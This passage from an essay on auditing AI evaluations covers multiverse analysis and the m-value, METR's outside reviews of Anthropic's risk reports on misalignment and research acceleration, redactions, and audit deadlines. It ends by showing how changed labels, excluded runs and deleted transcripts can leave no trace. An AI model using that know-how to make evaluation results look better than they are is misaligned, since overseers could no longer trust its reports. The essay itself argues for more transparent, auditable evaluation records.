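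For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that passed the AI review, and 71% of them pointed to a negative effect. The middle 95% of results spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The choice of method therefore added more uncertainty than the choice of survey respondents. These figures come from social survey data, so the spread across cleaning rules for an AI benchmark may be much smaller or larger.

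Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value" to measure how unusual a reported result is:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

If a team published the largest lead among the 24 combinations, m would be 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08. A low value suggests someone may have picked a flattering rule, but the value also depends on which analyses are on the list. For example, adding ten near-copies of one rule gives that rule more weight. AI agents make this check fairly cheap, since the full set of immigration analyses cost about $100. But the auditor can only test rules on data that still exist, so if a team deleted the runs it excluded, nobody can calculate the score with them included.

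### What METR could see at Anthropic

Most outsiders can't run any of these checks on a commercial laboratory because they don't have the old files or the transcripts. Three reviews that METR published in October and November 2026 show how much access an outside evaluator can get and how much of the evidence the public then sees.

| Review | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text | Redactions |
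|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October | Internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | None |
| Risks from automated research, November | Private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | METR described all those important to its conclusions |
| Speed of AI progress, November | About eleven weeks at the company, with interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

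The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's report. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic and said that none altered its conclusions. METR took on this review before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators, and expected later reviews to have different terms.

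Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff studied AI progress by holding about fifteen interviews and examining data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In one benchmark analysis, they estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Publishing that range lets readers see that the analysis could support anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling of the pace.

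But readers can't weigh most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These redactions differ from undocumented corrections because readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerned.

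Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of Anthropic's report described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was close to the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty.

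That doubt was relevant to whether Anthropic's models had reached the early warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. This wider access could let an evaluator compare versions or trace a verdict. But METR's three reviews assessed broad conclusions about risk and progress, not how people had changed individual labels or test results.

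Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies' safety claims are ready for auditing, because they are rarely specific and standardised enough to prove true or false. An auditor can easily check a claim that a model passed 359 of 491 runs after 17 changed verdicts and 9 exclusions, but checking a claim that its overall risk is low requires judgment even if every record is available.

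### The deadline for outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline puts into practice voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

These terms do not themselves require companies to keep evaluation records or show them to auditors. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team and a written testing procedure without seeing the first verdicts, the excluded runs or the old answer keys. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and could add such a requirement. Until then, auditors' access to these records probably depends on their contracts with each company.

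### Changes that no check can recover

Suppose a file holds 10,000 comparisons and answer A wins 6,000 of them. The raters may have entered exactly those labels, or they may have given A 5,500 wins before a reviewer switched another 500 labels to A. If the reviewer overwrote the labels and no earlier copy or log survives, the file is the same in both cases. New raters could judge the pairs again, but their opinions would not recover the original labels.

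Other changes are made before the first copy exists and leave no trace, as when a rater revises an answer before saving it. An engineer can delete a failed run and its transcript, and if nobody recorded the number of runs, the counts will still match. The people involved may remember some of these changes, but they are unlikely to remember hundreds of small decisions accurately.

Even when an old copy shows what changed, it rarely shows why, or what the person who made the change could see at the time. If nobody knows how many verdicts changed, the only value of *k* certain to cover them all is *n*, which allows any score from 0% to 100%.
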